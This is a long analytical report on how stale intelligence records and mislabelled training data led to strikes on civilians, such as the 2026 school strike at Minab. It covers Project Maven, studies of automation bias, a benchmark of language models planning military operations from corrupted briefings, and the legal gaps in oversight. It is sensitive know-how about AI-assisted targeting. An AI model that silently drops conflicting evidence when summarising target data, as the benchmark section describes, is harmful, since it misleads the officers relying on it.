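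According to CSIS, the software displays potential targets inside a yellow box, and people still review and confirm its labels. These reviews could also produce useful training data if analysts correct the mistakes. But if analysts hurriedly confirm wrong labels and developers use those confirmations in the next round of training, the software will be trained on its own mistakes. Public accounts don't explain whether Maven's developers use analysts' confirmations for training.

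### How a test can hide label errors

Before using recognition software, developers normally test it on pictures that were not used to train it. But the team that labeled the training pictures often labels the test pictures too, following the same instructions.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 images in a test have the wrong label, perhaps because the labellers mistook a type of water tanker for a missile carrier. The program learned from the same team's labels, so it repeats all 40 errors, and it makes 50 other mistakes on correctly labelled images. The test counts only the 50 disagreements with the labels, so the program scores 95%. It is actually wrong about 90 images, so its true accuracy is 91%.

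Suppose a second program recognises the water tankers correctly and makes the same 50 other mistakes. Its true accuracy is 95%, but the test marks its 40 correct answers about the tankers as wrong and gives it 91%. A buyer who trusted the test would choose the program that mistakes water tankers for missile carriers.

Random label errors, by contrast, usually make a program look less accurate than it is. They follow no pattern that the program could learn, so the test usually marks its correct answers wrong where the labels are wrong. A test is therefore most likely to overstate a program's accuracy when the training and test labels share a consistent mistake.

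An overall average can also hide how concentrated the errors are. Forty wrong labels are only 4% of the test, but they might include every water tanker in it. The program could then score very well on the test and still misidentify every water tanker.

Label errors are common in well-known public datasets. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the test sets of ten datasets that scientists use to compare programs. Software flagged examples whose labels looked suspicious, and people checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, about 10% for a collection of quick drawings, and well under 1% for a set of handwritten digits.

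They also found the same reversal as in the water tanker example. Some smaller, simpler programs did worse than larger ones under the original labels, but better on the images whose labels had been corrected. One likely explanation is that the larger programs were better at learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

These rates may not hold for military images. Errors could be more common, because a vehicle in a satellite picture may be only a few pixels wide and camouflage is meant to cause mistakes. But military labellers may have special training and secret information about what was there. Maven's training set had at least four million labelled images, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Even a 1% error rate would mean at least 40,000 wrong labels.

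Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them staff of the Pentagon's AI office, warn in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that poor data can lead to improper test results as well as poor performance, and they call vetting the data especially important for targeting. Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the scale the Pentagon has long used to judge whether technology is ready does not explicitly consider data quality. They propose a separate check of whether the training and test data are accurate and varied enough for the mission.

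Like the second check in the fingerprint example, this check would help most if it used different evidence, such as a photograph from the ground or the opinion of a specialist who knew the vehicle. The same applies to the Lavender sample. It was useful to check whether each person fought, and a reviewer could determine that only with a stricter definition than the one used for the training data.

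### Has a wrong image label led to a strike?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a strike to a mislabelled training image. The known fault at Minab was a wrong code in a database. Lavender is the closest case, but its labels described people rather than images, and the claim about civil defence workers does not connect a particular label to a particular death.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such an error would be very hard to trace. A trained program doesn't record which examples produced its weights. Investigators would need the picture the operator saw, the exact version of the software and the labelled images used to train it. They would also have to show that the operator relied on the box instead of recognising the object independently.

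Manson told Hendrix that some people say systems like Maven could make the military more accountable because they tag every piece of data. The tags would help investigators work out what an officer saw before a strike. To find a bad label, investigators would also need developers to keep the training images for each version of the software and record who labelled them and under which instructions.

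## Why later checks miss the error

A wrong label or an old address does no harm until somebody acts on it, and in each case so far, at least one later check should have caught the error. The table compares eight cases. It omits the missile parts sent to Taiwan because nobody used force there.

| Case | What was wrong | Who could have known | Check that should have caught it | Why it didn't | Time available |
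|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Stale record | The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 | Target vetting or a later review | The note never reached the official database, and reviewers kept approving the old entry | Years |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Guessed location and stale embassy address | Officials who had visited the new embassy | No-strike check | The list had the embassy's old address | About two months |
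| Kunduz, 2015 | Undelivered no-strike data | At least 35 people who had the hospital's coordinates | Comparing the aim with the list | The crew had no list, and the people with the list didn't know the aim | 68 minutes |
| Gaza convoy, 2024 | Undelivered convoy details | The liaison office and Southern Command | Identifying each vehicle before firing | The brigade didn't have the plan, and staff skipped the check for the last two vehicles | Hours to pass on the plan, minutes to fire |
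| Northern Iraq, 1994 | Missing flight times | The helicopter unit, an F-16 squadron and the radar plane's crew | Electronic and visual identification | The fighters showed no lasting friendly reply, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones | Minutes |
| Kandahar, 2001 | Silent default to the receiver's own position | Anyone who knew where the friendly troops were | Comparing the coordinates with the troops' position | The numbers looked normal | Probably minutes |
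| Takhar, 2010 | Wrongly joined identities | People who knew either man | Confirming who carried the phone | Analysts kept tracking the same phone | Nearly six months |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Mislabelled training data, reportedly | The team that trained the program | An officer's review of each name | The officer mainly checked that the person was a man | About 20 seconds |

Two of these rows are disputed. The coalition never accepted that it had confused two men in Takhar. On Lavender, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way the military used the system reflected how much certainty its commanders required. Both accounts of Lavender could be partly right, since an officer may spend 20 seconds on a name because the rules require nothing more.

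### More time would not always have helped

Three of the worst mistakes in the table, in Minab, Belgrade and Takhar, followed weeks, months or years in which people repeated checks that could not reveal the fault.

Kunduz, Gaza and northern Iraq were different because somebody on the side that fired had the right information that day. A few more minutes and one good question over the radio might have prevented the deaths. A rule telling people to slow down would therefore have been more likely to save the hospital in Kunduz than the school.

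Sometimes nobody realizes what is about to be hit. In Kunduz, the people who had the hospital's coordinates didn't know that a gunship was aiming at it. The officer who raised the alarm before the Belgrade bombing suspected that the target was the wrong office building, not that it was an embassy. Hindsight also makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators search until they find the person who had a doubt, but the public record contains no count of the doubts that turned out to be groundless.

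The table also includes only failures. When a reviewer notices a playground and removes a building from the list, newspapers don't report it. Six of the eight cases are American, probably in part because the United States has published more about its mistakes than most countries. These cases are good evidence of how checks fail, but not of how often they fail.

### Two checks that share a source

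Several checks can fail at once if they all rely on the same faulty source. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. It happened in Belgrade, where the target database and the no-strike list both had the embassy's old address.

A worked example shows how much this matters. All its inputs are assumptions:

- A command has 1,000 targets, and every one was military when analysts recorded it.
- Each year, 0.5% of military sites turn civilian.
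- Nobody has updated the records for seven years.
- Two checks follow, and each misses 20% of the wrong records.

After seven years, 0.995 to the power of 7, or about 96.6%, of the sites are still military. That leaves about 34 wrong targets.

If the two checks are unrelated, the chance that both miss a wrong record is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and about 1.4 wrong targets survive. But suppose both reviewers rely on the same database code. Let *b* be the share of misses common to both checks. The chance that both miss is then:

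0.2*b* + (0.2(1 − *b*))²

The first part covers misses with a shared cause, which makes both checks fail together, and the second covers the rest, where both checks fail only by chance.

| | *b* = 0 | *b* = ½ | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both checks miss | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Wrong targets left, seven-year-old records | 1.4 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Wrong targets left, one-year-old records | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

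When *b* is 1, the second check achieves nothing. Further checks of the same kind would also achieve nothing, though each signature would make the file look more trustworthy.

Making checks more independent can prevent more errors than making each one more accurate. Suppose half the misses are shared. If the command trained its reviewers so that each check missed 10% of wrong records instead of 20%, about 1.8 wrong targets would remain. Keeping the original reviewers but giving them unrelated sources would leave only 1.4. Using fresher records helps even more. With one-year-old records, about one wrong target remains even if the second check catches no additional errors.

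The example's results are not an estimate for Iran or any other war, because it leaves out a great deal. Nobody has published the real rate at which military sites turn civilian, and several buildings may change at once when a base shrinks. Records differ in age, and some were wrong from the start, like the location in Belgrade. Rushed reviewers will miss more errors, and a second reviewer may be less careful because a colleague has already signed. Checks also sometimes remove real military targets, which can get soldiers killed. The model also counts an empty shed and a full school as one error each.

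Checks can become dependent even when they don't share data. In northern Iraq, the schedule, the electronic reply and the pilots' own eyes were separate sources. But pilots who expected no aircraft in the area were more likely to mistake one for an enemy, so the first error made the later ones more likely. The same thing can happen when a reviewer sees a computer's answer before forming an opinion.

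### Do people defer to software?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, when people reject software they should have trusted. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because of faults in the automated identification system and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

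In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did this for ten aircraft, with parts of each picture hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

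People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to follow the software at first, then less willing as it grows.

However, changing an answer can be reasonable. The participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when they would have got about 2.5 by guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

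Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

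Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. Relying on testing is a sensible way to decide whom to trust, though it wouldn't protect a cadet from a well-tested program that had received a bad record.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the roughly 519 expected if 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them. The 45% therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

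Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not test what happens when someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. This gap matters more for Minab, because some Central Command staff reportedly made this kind of mistake when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

Participants in both aircraft studies also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the software's box around an object straight away. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, found that this order matters. The aircraft studies may therefore understate how much people defer to software that shows its answer first.

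### Soldiers who trusted the computer less

The most realistic experiment, however, found no evidence of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

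The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence about faulty data, since participants could approve fewer strikes overall without spotting the bad ones. The extra detail could even do harm if it came from the same faulty record, because three reassuring facts from one database are still only one source. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. A short experiment also can't reproduce the conditions of a night shift in which someone is making their fortieth approval.

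*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, found similar caution. No participant described blindly following the AI, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the study was about moral choices, and someone who distrusts a computer's moral judgment can easily still trust the coordinates it gives.

Other experiments have found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation. Participants often reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

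The results probably differ because the tasks do. Participants in the Israeli study had to decide whether to approve a strike, knowing the likely harm to civilians. Holbrook's participants had to interpret an ambiguous picture, and people who aren't sure what they saw have more reason to accept help. Checking an old facility record against a satellite photograph is closer to the second task. The reviewer is answering a routine factual question and may not be thinking about harm to children.

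### After a run of correct answers

Experienced people don't always catch a computer's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

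The participants were professionals doing their own job, so the study is more relevant to intelligence analysts than an aircraft quiz with students. But the researchers deliberately made the program wrong almost a third of the time, which users might notice in ordinary work.

A better program can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In the worked example above, a reviewer would see about 28 correct records for every wrong one. After two dozen careful checks that found nothing, it's natural to spend less time on the next. The Lavender officers had a similar reason to relax, since a sample check had shown them that the program was right 90% of the time.

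Warning people that software makes mistakes only partly protects them from its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which participants sorted pictures by whether they contained more dark or light cells. On the pictures that the simulated AI got wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. People who had the AI's help made errors 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it. People may need time to learn from a warning, and an officer who receives one on the first day of a war may not have that time.

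Psychology explains only part of this. If a command tells its staff to accept a program's list without looking at the raw intelligence, even a sceptical officer will pass on the errors. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute such failures to senior decisions, not individual bias. Commanders' careers matter too. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* points out that a commander who trusts personal judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can claim to have used the best tool available.

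Sometimes a process has already narrowed the options before a commander sees them, leaving no chance to disagree. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options but gives too much weight to the one the computer recommends. In northern Iraq, the radar crew removed the helicopters' marker from the display because its position was uncertain. Software could also hide uncertain information, and then even a careful person at the screen would have no reason to question the display.

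### Language models with bad intelligence

Software now also interprets some of the information. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. It had each model write a plan as a commander, then scored the plan from 0 to 1 for choosing targets, assigning forces, timing and protecting the commander's own troops.

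The researchers then damaged the information in two ways. They either deleted sentences from the scenario or replaced facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored as follows:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Full information | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

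Contradictions did far more damage than gaps of the same size. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the other instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious. When too much was missing, they often relied on whatever numbers remained. For example, if data on the terrain and the location of civilians was missing but the troop counts were still there, a model might compare only the sizes of the two armies.

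A human commander would also choose worse targets with half the briefing missing. Without human planners working from the same damaged briefings, it's hard to tell how much of the drop is due to the models. The instructions also told the models to draft a detailed plan, so it is not surprising that they seldom asked for clarification. Three of the nine models tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by experts in military law. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, so the scores are out of date.

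The contradictory scenarios are still relevant to Minab. If Maven had shown both the old database entry and the analyst's note from 2019, a language model summarising them might have chosen one and dropped the other. An officer reading the summary would then have missed the best available warning that something was wrong. But the old record by itself was a clear, complete and consistent description of a military building, and *WARBENCH* doesn't test how models handle such information when it is false.

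A benchmark also differs greatly from a real targeting system, where a model may only summarise documents for somebody else. Using a model for this limited task doesn't mean it is safe for larger ones. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that one Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't see how the military was using the model.

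### Does faster software leave more time for checking?

There is a good argument that software could improve checks. If a program sorts the images and fills in the forms, analysts can spend their time on questions that need judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this possibility and gives compliance with the laws of war as an example of what people could concentrate on, but says this would happen "in a perfect world".

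Some of the evidence on AI is promising, especially for cases where information fails to arrive. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) quotes figures from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, whose crews fly gunships like the one at Kunduz. He credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That intelligence concerned threats to the aircraft, but a system that fast could presumably also deliver a hospital's coordinates.

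*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested a program that pointed out possible targets to people looking for undersea threats. The program did not improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection performance with it did not decline as they became tired. Fatigue did make them more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying if the next step is an attack.

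The most direct evidence is what changed after Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also now uses more publicly available information in targeting, which could have revealed the school. This could reduce common-cause failure, because a business listing or a recent photograph doesn't depend on the old database. There are no public figures yet for how many bad records the new checks have found or missed.

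The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will spend the saved time on checking. Suppose a team has 40 working hours and needs four hours to prepare each target, so it can handle ten. Software then cuts preparation to ten minutes per target. The team could spend almost four more hours examining each of the ten targets, or it could prepare 240 targets and examine none of them further. The opening of the Iran war, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, looks much more like the second choice, as do the Lavender officers' accounts of commanders pressing for more names.

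Commanders can have good reasons to strike quickly, since destroying missile launchers on the first day may save the people their missiles would have hit. That reason is much weaker when the target is a building.

Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a deeper danger than automation bias. He compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day, or about 18,000 in a year. He worries that armies will destroy far more without breaking the law. Mistakes also multiply with the number of targets. With seven-year-old records and half the misses shared, the earlier example left 3.8 wrong targets in every 1,000. At that rate, 100 targets would probably include no wrong ones, while 18,000 would include about 68, even though the checks were just as good.

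A faster system therefore needs much better checks just to keep the number of mistakes from rising. The new warnings in Maven may provide some of that improvement, but Maven cannot correct the official database. If an analyst sees a warning and removes a school from one target list but leaves the database entry unchanged, the next person to build a list will find the school still recorded as a military building.

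## What existing rules cover when a system is not a weapon

Most existing rules would not have made anyone examine the faulty data before a strike like the one in Minab. Governments have written many rules about new weapons, and more recently about AI, but an old intelligence database is neither. The duty to verify targets should have made somebody look at the building, but even that duty doesn't extend to the rest of the database. An officer who takes a school off one target list but leaves the database unchanged may be careless without clearly breaking a law.

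### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy in this area is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it, unless an exception applies, such as for certain defensive systems. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

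The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its own targets once activated, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates officers chose seems to be semi-autonomous, so the directive probably covered the missile that hit the school. The directive requires realistic tests of whether such weapons work as intended, and the missile apparently worked as intended.

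DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not cover "systems that are not weapon systems". MIDB, the intelligence database, only stores records, and Maven recommends targets to people, so both appear to fall outside the directive. Maven could arguably be included, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for functions such as pointing out potential targets to operators. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. But the US Navy was firing Tomahawks long before Maven existed, so it is hard to call Maven a necessary part of the Tomahawk weapon system.

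The directive has a good rule about stale data, but it covers only autonomous weapons that need the senior review. Before forces use one, officials must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in its environment, use and "data inputs" that could make it fail. If the navy bought a drone that recognises enemy boats from stored pictures, for example, somebody would have to notice if local fishermen started buying the same model of boat. The directive requires no such monitoring when an officer picks a building from an old database, presumably because a person makes the decision. In Minab, however, the people relied on the same wrong entry as the software.

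The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Minab probably counts as one, on the argument that nobody intended to target schoolchildren. That isn't certain, because the commanders did intend to hit the building and were wrong about what it was. Even if it does count, the required tests are mainly designed to catch weapons that do something their operators didn't ask for.

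### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the committees may know more than the public.

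ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, objected that the directive never defines "appropriate levels" of human judgment and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Clearer definitions of autonomous weapons would help, but they still wouldn't cover a database.

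In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). He also asked which civilian harm staff were dealing with the risks of such systems. In his first question, he assumes that the new directive will cover decision-support systems, which the 2023 version does not appear to do.

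The June order also called for a separate policy on AI in "national security systems", which could cover Maven. The order defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, so a program that correctly ranks an outdated record could count as reliable. The order lists data pipelines and labelling systems among the technology that agencies should secure, but this is more likely to protect labels from tampering than from vague labelling instructions.

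The same order cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its guidance. That guidance had told agencies to assess the quality of the data behind "high-impact" uses of AI, so it addressed the problem more directly than most rules. It was apparently still in force when the missiles hit Minab, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon applied it to Maven.

### Is a database a "means or method of warfare"?

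Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state in the treaty that develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is called a *weapons review*. The United States is not bound by Article 36, but its own policies require legal reviews of weapons.

A missile is clearly a weapon, and a method is roughly a way of fighting, but lawyers disagree about whether software that helps people choose targets counts as a means or a method at all. On the narrow view, the article covers only things that cause harm and the ways of using them. Soldiers use maps and binoculars to aim, but nobody expects a government lawyer to review every new map. If the article covered databases, it would be hard to explain why it didn't also cover other reference material, such as phone books.

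The broad view rests on the article's purpose, which is to make states think about new ways of fighting before they adopt them. Software that helps a military attack 1,000 targets in a day changes how it fights far more than a new rifle would. This seems the better argument for a system like Maven, at least when commanders rely on it to plan a whole campaign, but it is much weaker for MIDB, which many people use for other purposes.

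Even under the broad view, a weapons review would probably not have saved the school. States normally review a system before adopting it or after making a major change to it, and the reviewer asks whether forces can use it lawfully. Forces obviously can use Maven lawfully. A good reviewer might also have asked how old Maven's source records were and what an officer would see if two of them conflicted, but would have had no reason to open the entry for one building in Minab. Governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers ask such questions.

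### The duty to look at the target

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to the attack itself, whether or not the software behind it counts as a weapon. Just Security's legal analysis of Minab argues that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but that target data must at least be reasonably current.

The analysis also describes Minab as a place where access was not denied, which is questionable because the town is in Iran. But the Americans could check the site without going there, since satellites had been photographing the playground for years. It is therefore hard to argue that checking was not feasible.

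Militaries also have a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Just Security says the investigation needs to resolve a separate legal question, whether anybody reassessed the target between the first missile and the later ones. If officers had programmed all the missiles in advance, they may never have had a chance to reassess it.

Under the duty to verify, somebody should therefore have looked at the school. But the duty falls on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and a DIA analyst who maintained the record in 2019 was probably doing neither. An officer can also fulfil the duty by checking one building, without asking how many other entries are equally old.

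Military lawyers who relied on the DIA's classification would not have found the error either, so Just Security attributes this part of the failure more to the system than to individuals.

### When is an honest mistake unlawful?

Public debate about Minab often mixes up whether the United States broke the law, whether the strike was a war crime, and whether anyone can be punished, though these questions may well have different answers.

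According to Just Security, the strike was unlawful on its face because a target must actually be a military objective, and the school was not. Under the more forgiving US view, an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is military. A careless belief doesn't meet this standard, even if it is sincere. For example, an officer who is shown a photograph of a playground but approves the target because the form lists it as a "naval building" may honestly believe the form, but that belief isn't reasonable.

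Failing to verify a target is also a separate violation. An officer who attacks a building without checking it has broken the rule even if the building turns out to be full of missiles.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime, so the division of work between the DIA, Central Command and Palantir doesn't reduce the United States' responsibility to Iran. A state that breaks these rules owes compensation, though governments often pay without admitting fault. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid China $28 million for the embassy. It also paid $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead, which it described as a voluntary payment.

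Convicting a person is much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Even gross negligence does not meet the statute's usual standard, and an officer who believed the school was a naval building did not intend to attack a school. The United States has not joined the statute, but many of its allies have. The main US law on war crimes also excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

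Some courts have accepted less than full intent. In its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Under that standard, the reported warnings about old Iranian target data could matter, but a prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander knew of a serious risk to civilians and accepted it.

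Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes committed by their subordinates. Just Security describes the test as whether the commander knew of the violation or consciously ignored information that clearly indicated it, but that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. The test for military commanders is easier to meet, because it is enough that they should have known. The difference may not matter in this case, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and there may not have been one if everybody in the chain thought the school was military.

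The most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, either deliberately or through negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anybody meant to hit a school, so Article 92 suits a missed check much better than the law on war crimes does.

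But it applies only to people in uniform, so it doesn't cover the DIA's many civilian analysts or Palantir's engineers. The prosecutor would also have to name someone whose job was to update the record or check the target.

When a mistake is spread across several offices, the state can be responsible even though no individual is guilty of a crime. This will seem unjust to the victims' families, but more prosecutions might not produce better records, because an analyst who fears a court-martial has a reason not to write down that a building on the target list looks like a school.

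States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and Pentagon rules require the same. Because this duty begins only after people have died, it can at best prevent later mistakes.

### The civilian harm programme

The Pentagon also had a programme for preventing civilian harm, whatever system caused it. In August 2022, after the drone strike in Kabul and newspaper investigations of earlier strikes, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan with 11 objectives. It called for civilian harm staff at the military's commands, better information about where civilians live and work, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One objective was to misidentify fewer targets, partly by having people challenge the assumptions behind identifications. An instruction in December 2023 made the plan standing policy and assigned responsibilities for it.

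This programme suited Minab better than the directive on autonomous weapons did, because it began with the people who might be harmed. But it did not require anyone to audit MIDB.

The programme needed enough staff and a defence secretary who supported it. In early 2025, under Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close the programme's office and the centre. Congress had already written the centre into law, which made it harder to abolish, but it could still be left with too few people to do its work. The cuts to Central Command's own team showed that the instruction could stop working even if the Pentagon didn't repeal it.

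Gallego also asked in June whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, had its own staff to analyse civilian harm during weapons development and testing. It would make sense to have such staff there, but Minab suggests that Central Command needed them at least as much.

### Europe's AI law leaves armies out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains almost exactly the rule that training labels need. Developers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. But the law does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company supplies it.

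As a result, a European company needs better-documented data to reject somebody for a warehouse job than an army needs to mark somebody as a militant. The EU accepted this difference because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states and because, according to the law's preamble, international law is the more appropriate way to regulate lethal force. But the relevant international law is mostly the duty to verify a target, which sets no standard for labels.

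Despite the exclusion, the AI Act can apply to a police force's use of a military recognition program. A supplier that sells the same program to armies and civilian customers may therefore have to check the program's data, which would also benefit the army. But the Act would not have covered MIDB, which is not AI, or an American strike on Iran.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, the 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The states will decide afterwards whether it is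 binding.

The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. The United States wanted voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the resulting agreement as watered-down. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward".

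A stronger agreement would probably not have covered decision-support systems either. The experts' 2025 working draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. UN guidance quoted by Jurist is similar. Maven doesn't fit this description if an officer approves each target, and a database fits it even less. The experts could still widen the definition, but any state could block the change by objecting.

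How much human involvement counts is open to argument. If an officer spends 20 seconds on each name, as reportedly happened with Lavender, the approval may be almost automatic. A state could then argue that the whole arrangement works like an autonomous weapon. But even if that argument succeeded, nobody would have to check the records behind the name, because the argument is about the approval.

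### The American defence bill for 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes almost every year, now contains many of the rules for military AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so Maven should qualify.

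The assessment could be useful, but Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and the requirement covers AI models without specifically addressing the records they use. The act also requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data an AI system learns from. An enemy changing a school's code to "naval building" is the sort of threat such a framework is meant to address, but a clerk's failure to update the code is not.

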